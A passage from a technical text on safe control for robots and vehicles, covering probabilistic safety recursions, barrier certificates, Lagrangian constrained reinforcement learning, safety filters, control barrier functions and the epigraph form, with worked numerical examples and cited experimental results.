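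The guarantee still depends on the assumed limit of 0.2 m/s², which three measurements cannot confirm. It also holds only under the conditions tested. If the engineer ran every test on a dry road, the safe set is wrong on ice, where the real disturbance lies outside the fitted set.

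## Computing the probability of staying safe

A worst-case analysis is of little use when slips have no upper limit, because a collision is always possible. The designer can still compute the probability of avoiding one. Suppose a robot's sideways slip in one step is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the robot starts 1 cm from a wall, it has an 84% chance of avoiding contact in that step. The chance rises to 98% from 2 cm and 99.9% from 3 cm. The sharp border between viable and doomed states is therefore replaced by a gradual change in probability over a few centimetres. The probability still jumps at the wall itself, from 50% at the surface to 0 inside.

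### Definition and recursion

The *safety probability* of a policy $\pi$ is the probability of staying out of the failure set $F$ for $N$ steps:

$$P_N^{\pi}(s) = \Pr\big(s_0,\dots,s_N \notin F \,\big|\, s_0 = s,\ \pi\big)$$

Let $\mathbf 1_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be 1 outside the failure set and 0 inside it. Multiplying these indicators along a run gives 1 if the whole run is safe, and a single visit to $F$ makes the product 0. The safety probability is therefore the expected value of the product:

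$$P_N^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb E\left[\prod_{t=0}^{N}\mathbf 1_{\text{safe}}(s_t)\right]$$

The first factor depends only on the current state, so it comes out of the expectation. By the Markov assumption, the expected product of the remaining factors is the safety probability of the next state with one step fewer to go. With the best action in each state, this gives

$$P_0(s) = \mathbf 1_{\text{safe}}(s),\qquad P_n(s) = \mathbf 1_{\text{safe}}(s)\,\max_a \int p(s'\mid s,a)\,P_{n-1}(s')\,ds'$$

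where $n$ is the number of steps left. The failure probability $1-P_N$ is also the expected total penalty in a problem that charges 1 for entering $F$, has no other rewards and does not discount.

In 2008, Abate, Prandini and colleagues gave the general formulation in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* and proved that such a recursion finds the safest policy. They built on a conference paper by Amin, Abate and colleagues, *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, which treated safety verification as an optimal control problem. In the 2008 formulation, systems can combine continuous variables with discrete modes, and the safe set can change over time. In its running example, the continuous variables are room temperatures and the mode is the room that a single active heater is warming.

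*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) proves that the safest policy requires neither randomness nor memory of earlier states. The policy does depend on how many steps are left.

The counterpart of the viability kernel is the *probabilistic safe set*, which contains every state that the best policy can keep safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

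$$S_N(\alpha) = \{\,s : P_N(s) \ge 1-\alpha\,\}$$

The set of states that count as safe grows with the accepted risk $\alpha$ and shrinks as the horizon $N$ gets longer, so "95% safe" means little unless the horizon is given. Since staying safe does not guarantee finishing the task, many papers compute the *reach-avoid probability*, the chance of reaching a target without entering $F$ first. The recursion is almost the same, but the value is fixed at 1 in the target and starts at 0 everywhere else.

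### A corridor with sideways slip

In one example, a robot drives in three steps through a corridor three lanes wide, with a wall on each side. In each step, the robot first slips one lane left or right, with probability 0.1 for each direction. It then moves up to one lane sideways, in a direction it chose before the slip.

With one step left, the middle lane is completely safe, because a slip from there only reaches an outer lane. In an outer lane, one slip in ten hits the wall before the steering takes effect, so the value is 0.9.

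With two steps left, the best action in the middle lane is to drive straight. The robot stays there with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends up in an outer lane:

$$P_2(\text{middle}) = 0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 0.9 = 0.98$$

In an outer lane the robot should steer inwards. It reaches the middle with probability 0.8, hits the wall with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.1 slips inwards first and ends up in the far lane:

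$$P_2(\text{outer}) = 0.8\times 1 + 0.1\times 0.9 = 0.89$$

Driving straight in an outer lane would give only $0.8\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 1 = 0.82$. Repeating the calculation once more completes the table.

| Steps left | Middle lane | Outer lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.873 |

For the full corridor, the safe set is empty at an accepted risk of 1%, contains only the middle lane at 5%, and contains all three lanes at 15%. As in the earlier corridor, a worst-case analysis would classify every position as doomed.

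### Why long horizons are hard

If the same corridor went on for 10 steps, the probability of staying safe from the middle lane would fall to 84%, and after 100 steps it would be 16%. A risk of 1% per step gives a $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ probability of staying safe for 100 steps, which is five seconds of driving in steps of 0.05 seconds. To be 99% safe over an hour, or 72,000 steps, the robot's average risk per step must be at most about one in seven million.

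This also affects planners that keep renewing a short plan. If each block of 100 steps is 99% safe, the probability of surviving 100 blocks is again only 37%.

Over an infinite horizon, the probability of staying safe is often exactly zero. Suppose that from every safe state, under every action, the noise moves the robot into the failure set with probability at least $\varepsilon > 0$. The robot then stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Laurenti and Lahijanian give additive Gaussian noise as an example, but their statement needs a bounded safe region. On an infinite plane with one obstacle, a robot can keep driving away, and the risk per step can shrink fast enough that the probability of ever colliding stays below 1.

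A more practical exception is a place where the noise stops. A parked robot with its brakes on doesn't slip, so the probability that a robot stays safe forever is the probability that it reaches a parking place without a collision. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* presents a method for limiting the risk over an infinite horizon, but a system can meet a limit below 100% only if it has such a way to stay safe. For most robots it is simpler to set the horizon to the length of the task and count stopping safely as part of the task.

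### How it differs from the worst-case margin

Computing the worst-case margin $U$ requires only a bound on the disturbance, whereas computing the safety probability requires its whole distribution. $U \ge 0.5$ m guarantees half a metre of clearance, while $P_N \ge 0.95$ means that the best policy has at most a 5% chance of failing. The probability does not measure distance, so it can be nearly 1 both 1 m and 10 m from a wall. A light touch and a full-speed crash also count equally as failures.

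The two can rank routes in opposite orders. Suppose slips have a standard deviation of 1 cm and don't accumulate, because the robot returns to its line after each step. Route A follows a wall for 200 steps with 3.1 cm to spare. Route B passes through a doorway in a single step with 2.5 cm to spare on each side.

| | Worst-case margin, slips capped at 3 cm | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Route A, along the wall | +0.1 cm | 82% |
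| Route B, through the doorway | −0.5 cm | 98.8% |

The worst-case analysis accepts A and rejects B, even though A exposes the robot 200 times to a risk of about 0.1% and B exposes it only once to a risk of 1.2%.

If slips cannot exceed 3 cm, A never fails and is the better route. Which route is better therefore depends on how often very large slips occur, which is the hardest part of the distribution to measure. If an engineer records 1,000 slips and none exceeds 3.1 cm, the true rate of larger slips could still plausibly be 0.3%. At that rate, a robot on route A would hit the wall in 45% of runs.

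A model can also treat some disturbances as random and others as adversarial. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* extends the recursion to this case, computing the highest probability of success against a worst-case adversary. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, give the example of a water tank where rainfall is random but demand can take any value in a range. The analyst assumes the highest demand to bound the risk of running dry, and the lowest to bound the risk of overflow. Similarly, a robot designer could treat wheel slip as random and a pedestrian's movements as adversarial. The same approach works when the mean and spread of the slip distribution are known only within limits.

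### Grids and linear programs

On a grid, the integral in the recursion becomes a sum over cells. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, show that the same values also solve a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It looks for the smallest functions $V_n$ that satisfy

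$$V_0(s) = 1,\qquad V_n(s) \ge \int_{\text{safe}} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\,ds'\quad\text{for every safe } s \text{ and every } a$$

In the corridor, for example, the constraint for driving straight in the middle lane is $V_2 \ge 0.98$. Every function that satisfies all the constraints is at least as large as the true safety probability, and the smallest such function equals it, apart from negligible sets of states.

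This allows the designer to replace the grid with a weighted sum of smooth bumps and let the program choose the weights. But if the bumps cannot reproduce the true function, the program returns a larger one, which overstates safety. For example, the constant function $V_n = 1$ satisfies every constraint, yet it assigns every state a probability of 1 of staying safe. In practice the program checks the constraints only at sampled states, so even the upper bound can fail between samples.

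Schmid and Lygeros tested the grid and bump versions on a robot that repeatedly turns and drives 3 m in a noisy direction until it reaches a corner of a 50 by 50 m room with interior walls. The bumps generally gave higher reach-avoid probabilities than the grid, and their plots had visible gaps. Computing 20 time steps on a laptop took 90 seconds with 100 by 100 grid cells and 5,355 seconds with 20 by 20 bumps. The grid was faster mainly because the program computed its transition probabilities once and stored them, while it drew new samples for the bumps at every time step. Storing the probabilities is feasible only with few state variables.

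A plain grid has errors too, since one point stands for a whole cell. *Interval* methods compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of staying safe. For each pair of cells, they find the lowest and highest probability of moving from any point in the first cell to the second, then assume the transition probabilities within these ranges that are worst for safety. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the lower bound converges to the true safety probability as the cells shrink.

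### Barrier certificates

A *stochastic barrier certificate* avoids the backward recursion altogether. It is a function $B(s)$ that is never negative and is at least 1 throughout the failure set. In every safe state, its expected value may rise by at most a constant $\beta$ per step:

$$\mathbb E[B(s')] \le B(s) + \beta$$

With no steps left, the failure probability is 1 inside $F$ and 0 outside, so $B$ is at least as large everywhere. Each step backwards in the recursion adds at most $\beta$, which gives

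$$P_N(s) \ge 1 - B(s) - N\beta$$

This bound errs on the safe side, and finding it requires a single function instead of one for each time step.

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare several methods on a point that moves along a line, each step being a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The point starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. One barrier that is easy to find by hand is $B(x) = x^2$. It is at least 1 outside the allowed interval, and its expected value rises by $0.1^2 = 0.01$ per step wherever the point is. It is at most 0.0625 at the start, and its expected value rises by 0.1 over ten steps, so the safety probability is at least $1 - 0.0625 - 0.1 = 0.8375$.

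| Method | Guaranteed safety probability |
|---|---|
| $B(x) = x^2$, by hand | 0.8375 |
| Computed polynomial, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Computed polynomial, degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural network barrier | 0.802 |
| Interval method, 20 cells | 0.751 |
| Interval method, 100 cells | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

(The published comparison also lists 0.001 for a computed polynomial of degree 2. Since $x^2$ has degree 2 and gives 0.8375, that figure reflects how the search was set up and not what quadratic barriers can achieve.)

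The best barrier guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 16%, while the true rate is 1.2%. Higher-degree polynomials barely help, because $\beta$ has to be large enough for the worst state in the safe region, and the bound adds it at every step. The bound also gets looser as the horizon grows. For $B(x) = x^2$, it guarantees nothing after 94 steps, when the true probability of staying safe is still about 40%. The interval method with 100 cells comes much closer to the true probability but, like any grid, is practical only for a few state variables. Barriers only partly avoid this limit, because the number of polynomial terms and the work of checking a neural barrier also increase steeply with the number of variables.

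Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, relax the conditions. They let the expected value of $B$ change by a constant factor as well as by a constant amount, and they weaken the restriction that earlier versions placed on these two constants to keep the proof valid inside the failure set. In their first example, the true failure probability over 50 steps is 0.232. The best bound improved only from 0.590 to 0.589, but the new method was much less sensitive to the choice of factor. At a factor of 1.01 it gave 0.59, compared with 0.74 for the older method. In a second example, a random walk like the one above, the new conditions did not improve on the best earlier ones.

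If $\beta$ is zero, the bound no longer depends on the horizon. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan use this for systems with both random and adversarial disturbances. If their barrier is at most $\delta$ in the starting states and above $\Delta$ in the failure set, the failure probability over any horizon is at most $\delta/\Delta$. Under certain convexity conditions, the designer can check the barrier using only the mean of the noise. The bound can be loose. In one of their examples, a coordinate starts at 1 or below and the system fails if it reaches 3, which gives a bound of 1/3, but the true probability is 0 because the coordinate can never rise above its starting value. When a barrier gives a loose bound, it is worth checking whether a worst-case analysis proves the system safe.

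### Learning the probability from experience

All these methods need a model of the noise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) instead learns the failure probability from runs. The method first assumes that almost every state is unsafe, then adds states to the safe set as it gathers evidence that they are safe. A robot that always follows the safest policy rarely visits the border of this set, so its estimates there stay poor. A second policy therefore explores the border, taking as much risk as the risk limit allows. Without approximation errors, the safe set would only grow and the robot would stay within the risk limit throughout training.

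The experiments compared the learned safe sets with the true ones at an accepted risk of 20%. On a point mass with two state variables, the method found 44% of the true safe set on average after 100 million steps, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated arm with two joints, it wrongly labelled 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the baseline. The method's best run found 77.7% of the true set, but results varied widely between runs.

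Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a network $p(s)$ to estimate the failure probability in much larger problems, with up to 76 observed variables. At each step, the network moves towards

$$\max\{\mathbf 1_F(s),\ \gamma\,p(s')\}$$

where $\mathbf 1_F$ is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The estimate then determines how much weight the training gives to reward and how much to safety. The policies generally combined high rewards with few violations, but the experiments measured reward and cost, not whether the estimated probabilities were right.

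One reason to be careful with such estimates is the discount factor, which Huh and Yang also use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that is certain to lead to a crash in 100 steps gets a value of 0.37 instead of 1.

The other reason is that Ganai and colleagues define the safest policy as the one with the lowest expected cost of violations, which may not be the one with the lowest probability of a violation. A policy that commits a violation in half of all runs, at a cost of 1, has an expected cost of 0.5. One that commits a violation in a tenth of runs, at a cost of 10, has an expected cost of 1, so the first counts as safer.

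Rare failures also take many runs to measure. If a policy fails on average once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 runs will contain about ten failures, give or take three. An accepted risk of 20% is much easier to check than the far smaller risks that matter on a road.

### When the policy uses up the accepted risk

Maximising the safety probability can make a robot very cautious, as *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) points out. A common alternative is to minimise the task cost while requiring a minimum safety probability. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) does this in continuous time, defining the failure probability as the chance that the path leaves the safe set.

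Such a requirement can lead the lowest-cost policy to choose certain failure some of the time. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision between two actions. The first has zero cost and always fails, while the second has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required safety probability is 25%, the lowest-cost policy picks each action with probability 1/2, even though always picking the second would double the chance of success.

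Schmid and colleagues remove the incentive by counting only the cost of safe runs. To do this, they add the cost so far to the state and make the failure set absorbing. In simulations of a delivery robot that had to succeed in at least 60% of runs, the standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. The new policy reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. The method does not maximise safety, so a designer who wants the robot to be as safe as possible has to specify that separately. In the single-decision example, giving up half the time is still optimal, though always trying is now equally good.

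## Combining safety and the task in one policy

The task value function ranks actions by reward, and a safety function ranks them by margin or risk. The two functions often rank different actions highest, but the robot can only take one. Designers can resolve this conflict in four main ways: limit the expected cost of failures, correct unsafe actions just before the robot carries them out, add a cost budget to the state, or learn a single value function in which the safety value caps the reward.

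### Limiting the expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* attaches a cost to failures, for example 1 for entering the failure set, and keeps the expected discounted cost $J_c$ under a limit $\eta$ while maximising the expected discounted reward $J_r$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le \eta$$

The usual algorithm turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty during training. It looks for a solution of

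$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \big\{J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-\eta)\big\}$$

where $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, then adds a small multiple of $J_c-\eta$ to $\lambda$, without letting it fall below zero. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare, so the designer chooses a limit instead of guessing a penalty.

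This works less well when the limit is above zero. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. A robot can stay in state 1, which earns nothing, or leave for state 2, which earns a reward of 1 but counts as a failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on the discounted risk is 0.01. The reward and the failure both come one step later, so if the robot leaves with probability $\theta$, its expected reward and its risk are both $0.1\,\theta$. The best policy within the limit is therefore to leave with probability 0.1.

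Now replace the limit with a penalty $p$. The robot pays it one step after the reward, so its weight is only 0.01, and the objective becomes

$$0.1\,\theta - 0.01\,p\,\theta = 0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1\,p)$$

| Penalty | Objective if the robot leaves | Optimal $\theta$ | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 11 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Below 10 the robot always leaves, at ten times the permitted risk. Above 10 it never leaves and gives up all the reward. At exactly 10 every policy ties, including the right one. (As a multiplier on the discounted risk itself, the critical value is 1. The penalty has to be ten times larger because it arrives a step later.)

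The *strong duality* theorem guarantees that, at the right multiplier, at least one optimal policy also solves the original problem, but the algorithm may return a different one. The tie arises because the best policy under a risk limit often has to randomise, and a policy that maximises a value function randomises only between actions of equal value. In a learned value function, small errors break the tie, and the robot then always stays or always leaves.

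A designer could get the right mixture by choosing a policy at random before each run, with a one in ten chance of following the "leave" policy. This formally satisfies the limit, but only through deliberate failures, as in the earlier example with a required safety probability. Choosing at random at every step is worse, because the robot is then certain to leave eventually. If it chooses "leave" with a probability of about 0.09 per step, the discounted risk is still 0.01, since discounting gives late failures little weight.

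A limit of zero avoids the tie, since the problem then reduces to ordinary reward maximisation inside the viability kernel, and under the conditions described earlier any large enough penalty solves it. However, So and Fan (2023) point out in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* that with a zero limit the multiplier $\lambda$ can never fall, and it keeps rising as long as any violation remains. Suppose that 5% of training runs start in doomed states, that each of these runs has a violation of at least 1, and that every update adds 0.1 times the average violation to $\lambda$. After 100,000 updates the multiplier is at least 500, however good the policy has become, and the safety term dominates the training signal. Dividing the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ keeps the numbers small but leaves the task with at most 0.2% of the weight.

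One remedy is a multiplier that depends on the state, usually a second neural network, which can grow large in states where a violation is unavoidable and stay small elsewhere. Ganai and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind that minimises the worst future violation whenever the robot is outside the safe region. This objective does not reward recovery. Suppose a car is 3 m/s over a speed limit. One policy gets it back under the limit at the next step, and another keeps it 2 m/s over the limit forever. The worst violation is 3 under both policies, but the discounted sum of violations at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 3 for the first and 21 for the second. Ganai and colleagues therefore minimise the sum. They prove that, without noise and with a discount factor close enough to 1, the resulting policy returns to the safe region whenever that is possible.

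### Filtering the action

A *safety filter* leaves the task policy alone and checks each action before the robot carries it out. The simplest version uses the safety value function $U$:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the worst next state and looks up its safety value.
3. If the value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, it takes the action with the highest safety value.

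The vehicle never leaves the kernel if it starts inside it, $U$ and the motion model are right, and the disturbances stay within their bounds. This holds for any task policy, including a badly trained one. The same filter also works for new tasks, which is probably its biggest practical advantage.

The filter's typical fault is jitter. For example, suppose a small robot can drive towards or away from a wall at 1 m/s and chooses a direction every 0.05 seconds. Its goal is behind the wall, and its task policy, trained without the wall, always drives straight at the goal. Starting 12 cm from the wall, the robot moves to 7 cm and then to 2 cm. The next step would hit the wall, so the filter sends the robot back to 7 cm. There the filter accepts the policy's action again, so the robot returns to 2 cm and keeps reversing direction 20 times a second. Rao and colleagues note that such interventions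 are especially unwelcome when a person shares control of the vehicle.

### Smoother corrections with a control barrier function

A *control barrier function* makes the filter intervene gradually. It is a function $h(s)$ that is non-negative on the set where the vehicle must stay. In each state of that set, some action has to satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha\,h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the border $h$ may fall quickly, close to the border only slowly, and on the border not at all. For the small robot, $h$ can be the distance to the wall, and the condition limits its speed towards the wall to $\alpha$ times that distance. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, it may approach at 24 cm/s from 12 cm away and at 4 cm/s from 2 cm. The remaining distance halves every 0.35 seconds and the robot never has to reverse. (With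 steps of 0.05 seconds, $\alpha$ must not exceed 20 per second, or a single step could carry the robot past the border.)

In many vehicle models the controls $u$ enter the equations of motion linearly. The condition is then a single linear inequality $g^\top u \ge b$, where $g$ and $b$ depend on the state. If the proposed controls break it, the smallest sufficient correction is

$$u = u_{\text{task}} + \frac{b-g^\top u_{\text{task}}}{g^\top g}\;g$$

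This takes a few multiplications. Suppose the robot can move in two directions and, from 12 cm away, proposes 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it. Here $g=(-1,0)$ and $b=-0.24$, so the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.24 m/s and leaves the speed along it at 0.5 m/s.

Distance alone is not enough for a vehicle with momentum. Brakes change a car's speed, and only the speed changes its distance. If $h$ is the distance $d$, then $\dot h = -v$, which does not contain the control, so the filter cannot affect $\dot h$ by changing the control. The same problem occurs in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gives a weighted version of the formula above for two masses on springs. The controls are forces, and one mass may not overtake the other by more than 0.02. Because $h$ depends only on the positions,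 $g$ is zero, and the correction as printed divides by zero whenever it is needed.

The safety value function solves this problem for the braking car, because it already accounts for speed. With $h = d - v^2/(2\times 5)$ and a chosen deceleration $b_r$, $h$ changes at the rate $-v + v\,b_r/5$, and the condition becomes

$$b_r \ge 5\left(1-\frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

At 10 m/s the filter demands the following deceleration, in m/s²:

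| Distance to the wall | Reserve $h$ | $\alpha = 1$ per second | $\alpha = 5$ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | 2.5 | 0 |
| 12 m | 2 m | 4 | 0 |
| 11 m | 1 m | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 m | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A small $\alpha$ gives a comfortable ride but makes the car slow down early. A very large $\alpha$ brings back the abrupt switch at the border. The required braking never exceeds the 5 m/s² that the brakes can deliver, so the filter always has a permitted action inside the kernel.

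This last property is hard to get for a general vehicle. Designers often pick a cautious set inside the kernel by hand, and Massiani and colleagues warn that some of these sets are impossible for a vehicle to stay inside. For example, suppose the rule is to stay in the kernel and at least 5 m from the wall. A car 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s satisfies the rule, but it needs 2.5 m to stop, so it will break the rule even if it brakes immediately. The filter then has no permitted action, even though the car can stop before it reaches the wall.

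### What filtering costs the task

Without the jitter, the small robot still does not reach its goal. It creeps up to the wall instead of bouncing in front of it, and receives no reward. In the earlier thin-wall example, the path around the wall had a value of 0.3, but training without the wall does not teach the policy to take that path.

Rao and colleagues measured this kind of loss on a problem small enough to solve exactly, with about 60,000 grid states. A point mass must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward peaks at 1.2. They gave every filter the exact set of safe actions, and no filter failed. Switching to the safest action near the border lost 0.45 in value on average, compared with the best safe policy. Correcting to the nearest safe action lost 0.30, as did choosing the safe action with the highest unconstrained task value. Because the safe set was exact, this last loss came from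 the task values, which were computed as if the mass could leave the permitted region later.

Rao and colleagues call these filtered policies near-optimal, so the loss can be small when the task values are roughly right. Training the task policy with the filter on should reduce the loss further, because the policy can then learn to go round the wall. *Action aliasing* complicates this training. Near the border, many proposed actions lead to the same corrected action, so the learner cannot tell from the results which proposal was better.

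### Adding a cost budget: the epigraph form

A filter keeps safety and the task in separate functions. Putting a hard constraint directly into the task value function can make that function jump. Let $J(s)$ be the lowest total cost of finishing the task from state $s$ without entering the failure set. $J$ is infinite in doomed states, so for the braking car it jumps at the border of the kernel. It can also jump between two finite values. Suppose a robot can take a short route past an obstacle at a cost of 4, or a long route with half a metre of clearance at a cost of 10. $J$ is 4 if the short route clears the obstacle by 1 cm, but 10 if it overlaps the obstacle by 1 cm.

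The *epigraph form* replaces this function with a smoother one that has an extra input, a budget $z$:

$$E(s,z)=\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\max_{t\ge0}\,(-\ell(s_t)),\ \ \sum_{t\ge0} c(s_t) - z\Big\}$$

The first term is the worst violation along the way, and the second is the amount by which the total cost exceeds the budget. $E$ is at most zero exactly when some policy avoids the failure set and stays within the budget. The smallest budget for which this is possible is therefore the cost of the best safe policy:

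$$J(s)=\min\{\,z : E(s,z)\le 0\,\}$$

(The *epigraph* of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. Here the points with $E\le 0$ form the epigraph of $J$.)

In the example with two routes, a budget of 6 gives these values:

| Clearance on the short route | $J$ | $E$ with a budget of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 4 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 m | 4 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 m | 10 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 m | 10 | 0.2 |

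$J$ jumps while $E$ passes steadily through zero, so a network can learn the right-hand column much more easily. A small error in that column moves the border by a few centimetres instead of changing a cost from 10 to 4. Doomed states also get ordinary finite values, which are positive for every budget.

However, continuity is not guaranteed over an infinite horizon. The unstable system from the discussion of penalties can stay at $x=1$ with a margin of 1, but it fails from any point beyond that. The worst violation itself jumps at $x=1$, and adding a budget does not remove the jump.

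The recursion treats the budget like money. Each step spends its cost, and the rest of the run has to manage with what is left:

$$E(s,z)=\max\Big\{-\ell(s),\ \min_a E\big(f(s,a),\,z-c(s)\big)\Big\}$$

When the budget $z$ is large, the violation term is the larger term in the maximum and the policy concentrates on safety; when $z$ is small, the policy concentrates on cost. Unlike a multiplier, $z$ is subtracted inside the maximum, so a large value does not inflate the training signal. Its range is also easier to choose because it has the same units as the task cost.

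### Results with the epigraph form

In 2023 So and Fan used this form for tasks in which a vehicle must reach a goal region and stay there without ever entering a forbidden one. They trained a policy and a value function on random states and random budgets. For each state they then searched for the smallest budget with $E\le0$, and trained another network to predict it. Their tests included a one-legged hopper with 12 state variables and a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17. The jet had to settle at low altitude inside a narrow corridor.

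| Method | Hopper: safe | Hopper: settled | F-16: safe | F-16: settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0% | 89% | 0% | 92% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 68% | 66% | 66% | 74% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 4% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 72% | 9% | 83% | 1% |
| Epigraph form | 83% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

The multiplier method learned to stay safe on the jet but almost never completed the task, as expected when the multiplier keeps rising. The larger penalty did worse than the smaller one on both safety and the task, probably because it disrupted training. Some test runs may have started in doomed states, so 100% may not have been possible.

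The jet results also show the effect of the budget. With a fixed budget of 1.8, the jet stayed safe in 86% of runs but settled in only 2%. With a budget of 0, it stayed safe in 79% and settled in 84%. With predicted budgets, it came close to the higher rate on both measures. Its safety rate was a little below 86%, which So and Fan attribute to small errors in the network that predicts the budget.

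In February 2026, Wang and colleagues extended the approach to several agents that act in continuous time, at irregular intervals. They argue that training on random budgets adds noise, because the best action in a state changes with the budget drawn. Their method trains one network for the task cost and one for the worst violation, neither of which depends on $z$, and computes the best budget from the two during training. The final policy needs only the state, so no search is needed while the robots move.

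The tests used groups of two or three agents that had to avoid obstacles and each other, and simulated running robots whose joints were divided among up to eight agents. The method had nearly the lowest cost and the fewest violations in every scenario. The multiplier methods were less stable, and a barrier-function method kept violations reasonably low but tended to be too cautious. Budgets below the computed one raised the violation rate sharply and reduced cost only slightly, while budgets above it had the opposite effect.

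Wang and colleagues also compared versions with and without the epigraph form on the two masses. The version without it penalized violations, and its predicted values were so far off that the plot shows them divided by 20. The version with it closely followed a reference solution, but that solution uses the correction formula with the zero in it, so the match provides little evidence about behaviour at the border itself.

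Noise is the main weakness. Weak random disturbances made almost no difference, but stronger ones made the policies unstable and sometimes caused them to fail. Neither the definition of $E$ nor the training method accounts for random motion.

### One value function with a safety cap

The *joint Bellman operator*, which Rao and colleagues published in October 2026, builds the safety value into the recursion for the task. It uses two functions. $U_\pi$ is the safety value of the current policy, and it satisfies the discounted safety equation with the policy's own action in place of the safest one:

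$$U_\pi(s,a,w)=(1-\gamma)K\ell(s)+\gamma\min\big\{K\ell(s),\ \mathbb E\,[U_\pi(s',\pi(s'))]\big\}$$

Here $\pi(s')$ includes the reply of the opponent who chooses the disturbance $w$, and $K$ is a number that scales the margin. The joint value $Q$ then satisfies

$$Q(s,a,w)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,K\ell(s)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}\min_{w'}Q(s',a',w')\big],\ U_\pi(s,a,w)\Big\}$$

where $r$ is the reward, which must not be negative. The second minimum is a cap. If the safety value is high, the cap does nothing and the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation. If an action leads to failure, its safety value is negative, and no amount of future reward can make up for that.

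A small example shows why $K$ has to be large. Suppose a robot can work forever at either of two spots, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Spot A gives a reward of 1 per step, so its true value is 10. Spot B gives 0.8 per step, so its true value is 8. A has 0.5 m of clearance and B has 1 m. Both are safe, so the robot should choose A. With $K=10$, however, the safety value at A is 5, which caps the joint value at $0.1\times1+0.9\times5=4.6$. The cap leaves B's value at 8, so the robot chooses B. The cap no longer lowers A's value once the safety value there reaches $1+10=11$, which requires $K=22$.

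In general the sufficient scale is

$$K^*=\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that the safe policies can have anywhere in the kernel, measured with $K=1$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta$ equal to 5 cm, $K^*$ is already 2,020. On the exact border of a continuous kernel the guaranteed margin is usually zero, and then no finite $K$ is enough. Rao and colleagues prove for this case that the lost reward shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, provided that keeping a tiny extra margin costs only a tiny amount of reward.

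Results on the point-mass problem confirm that the scale $K$ matters. With $K=20{,}000$, the joint method matched the best safe policy exactly. With $K=10{,}000$, it lost 0.54 in reward on average, more than any of the filters, and with $K=1{,}000$ it lost 5.6. It was safe at every scale, so too small a $K$ reduced only the reward in this problem.

### Two learning speeds and what the proof assumes

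$Q$ determines the policy, the policy determines $U_\pi$, and $U_\pi$ caps $Q$. Each equation is a contraction if the other function stays fixed, but the pair may not be, because a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the best action in some state and abruptly change the safety value.

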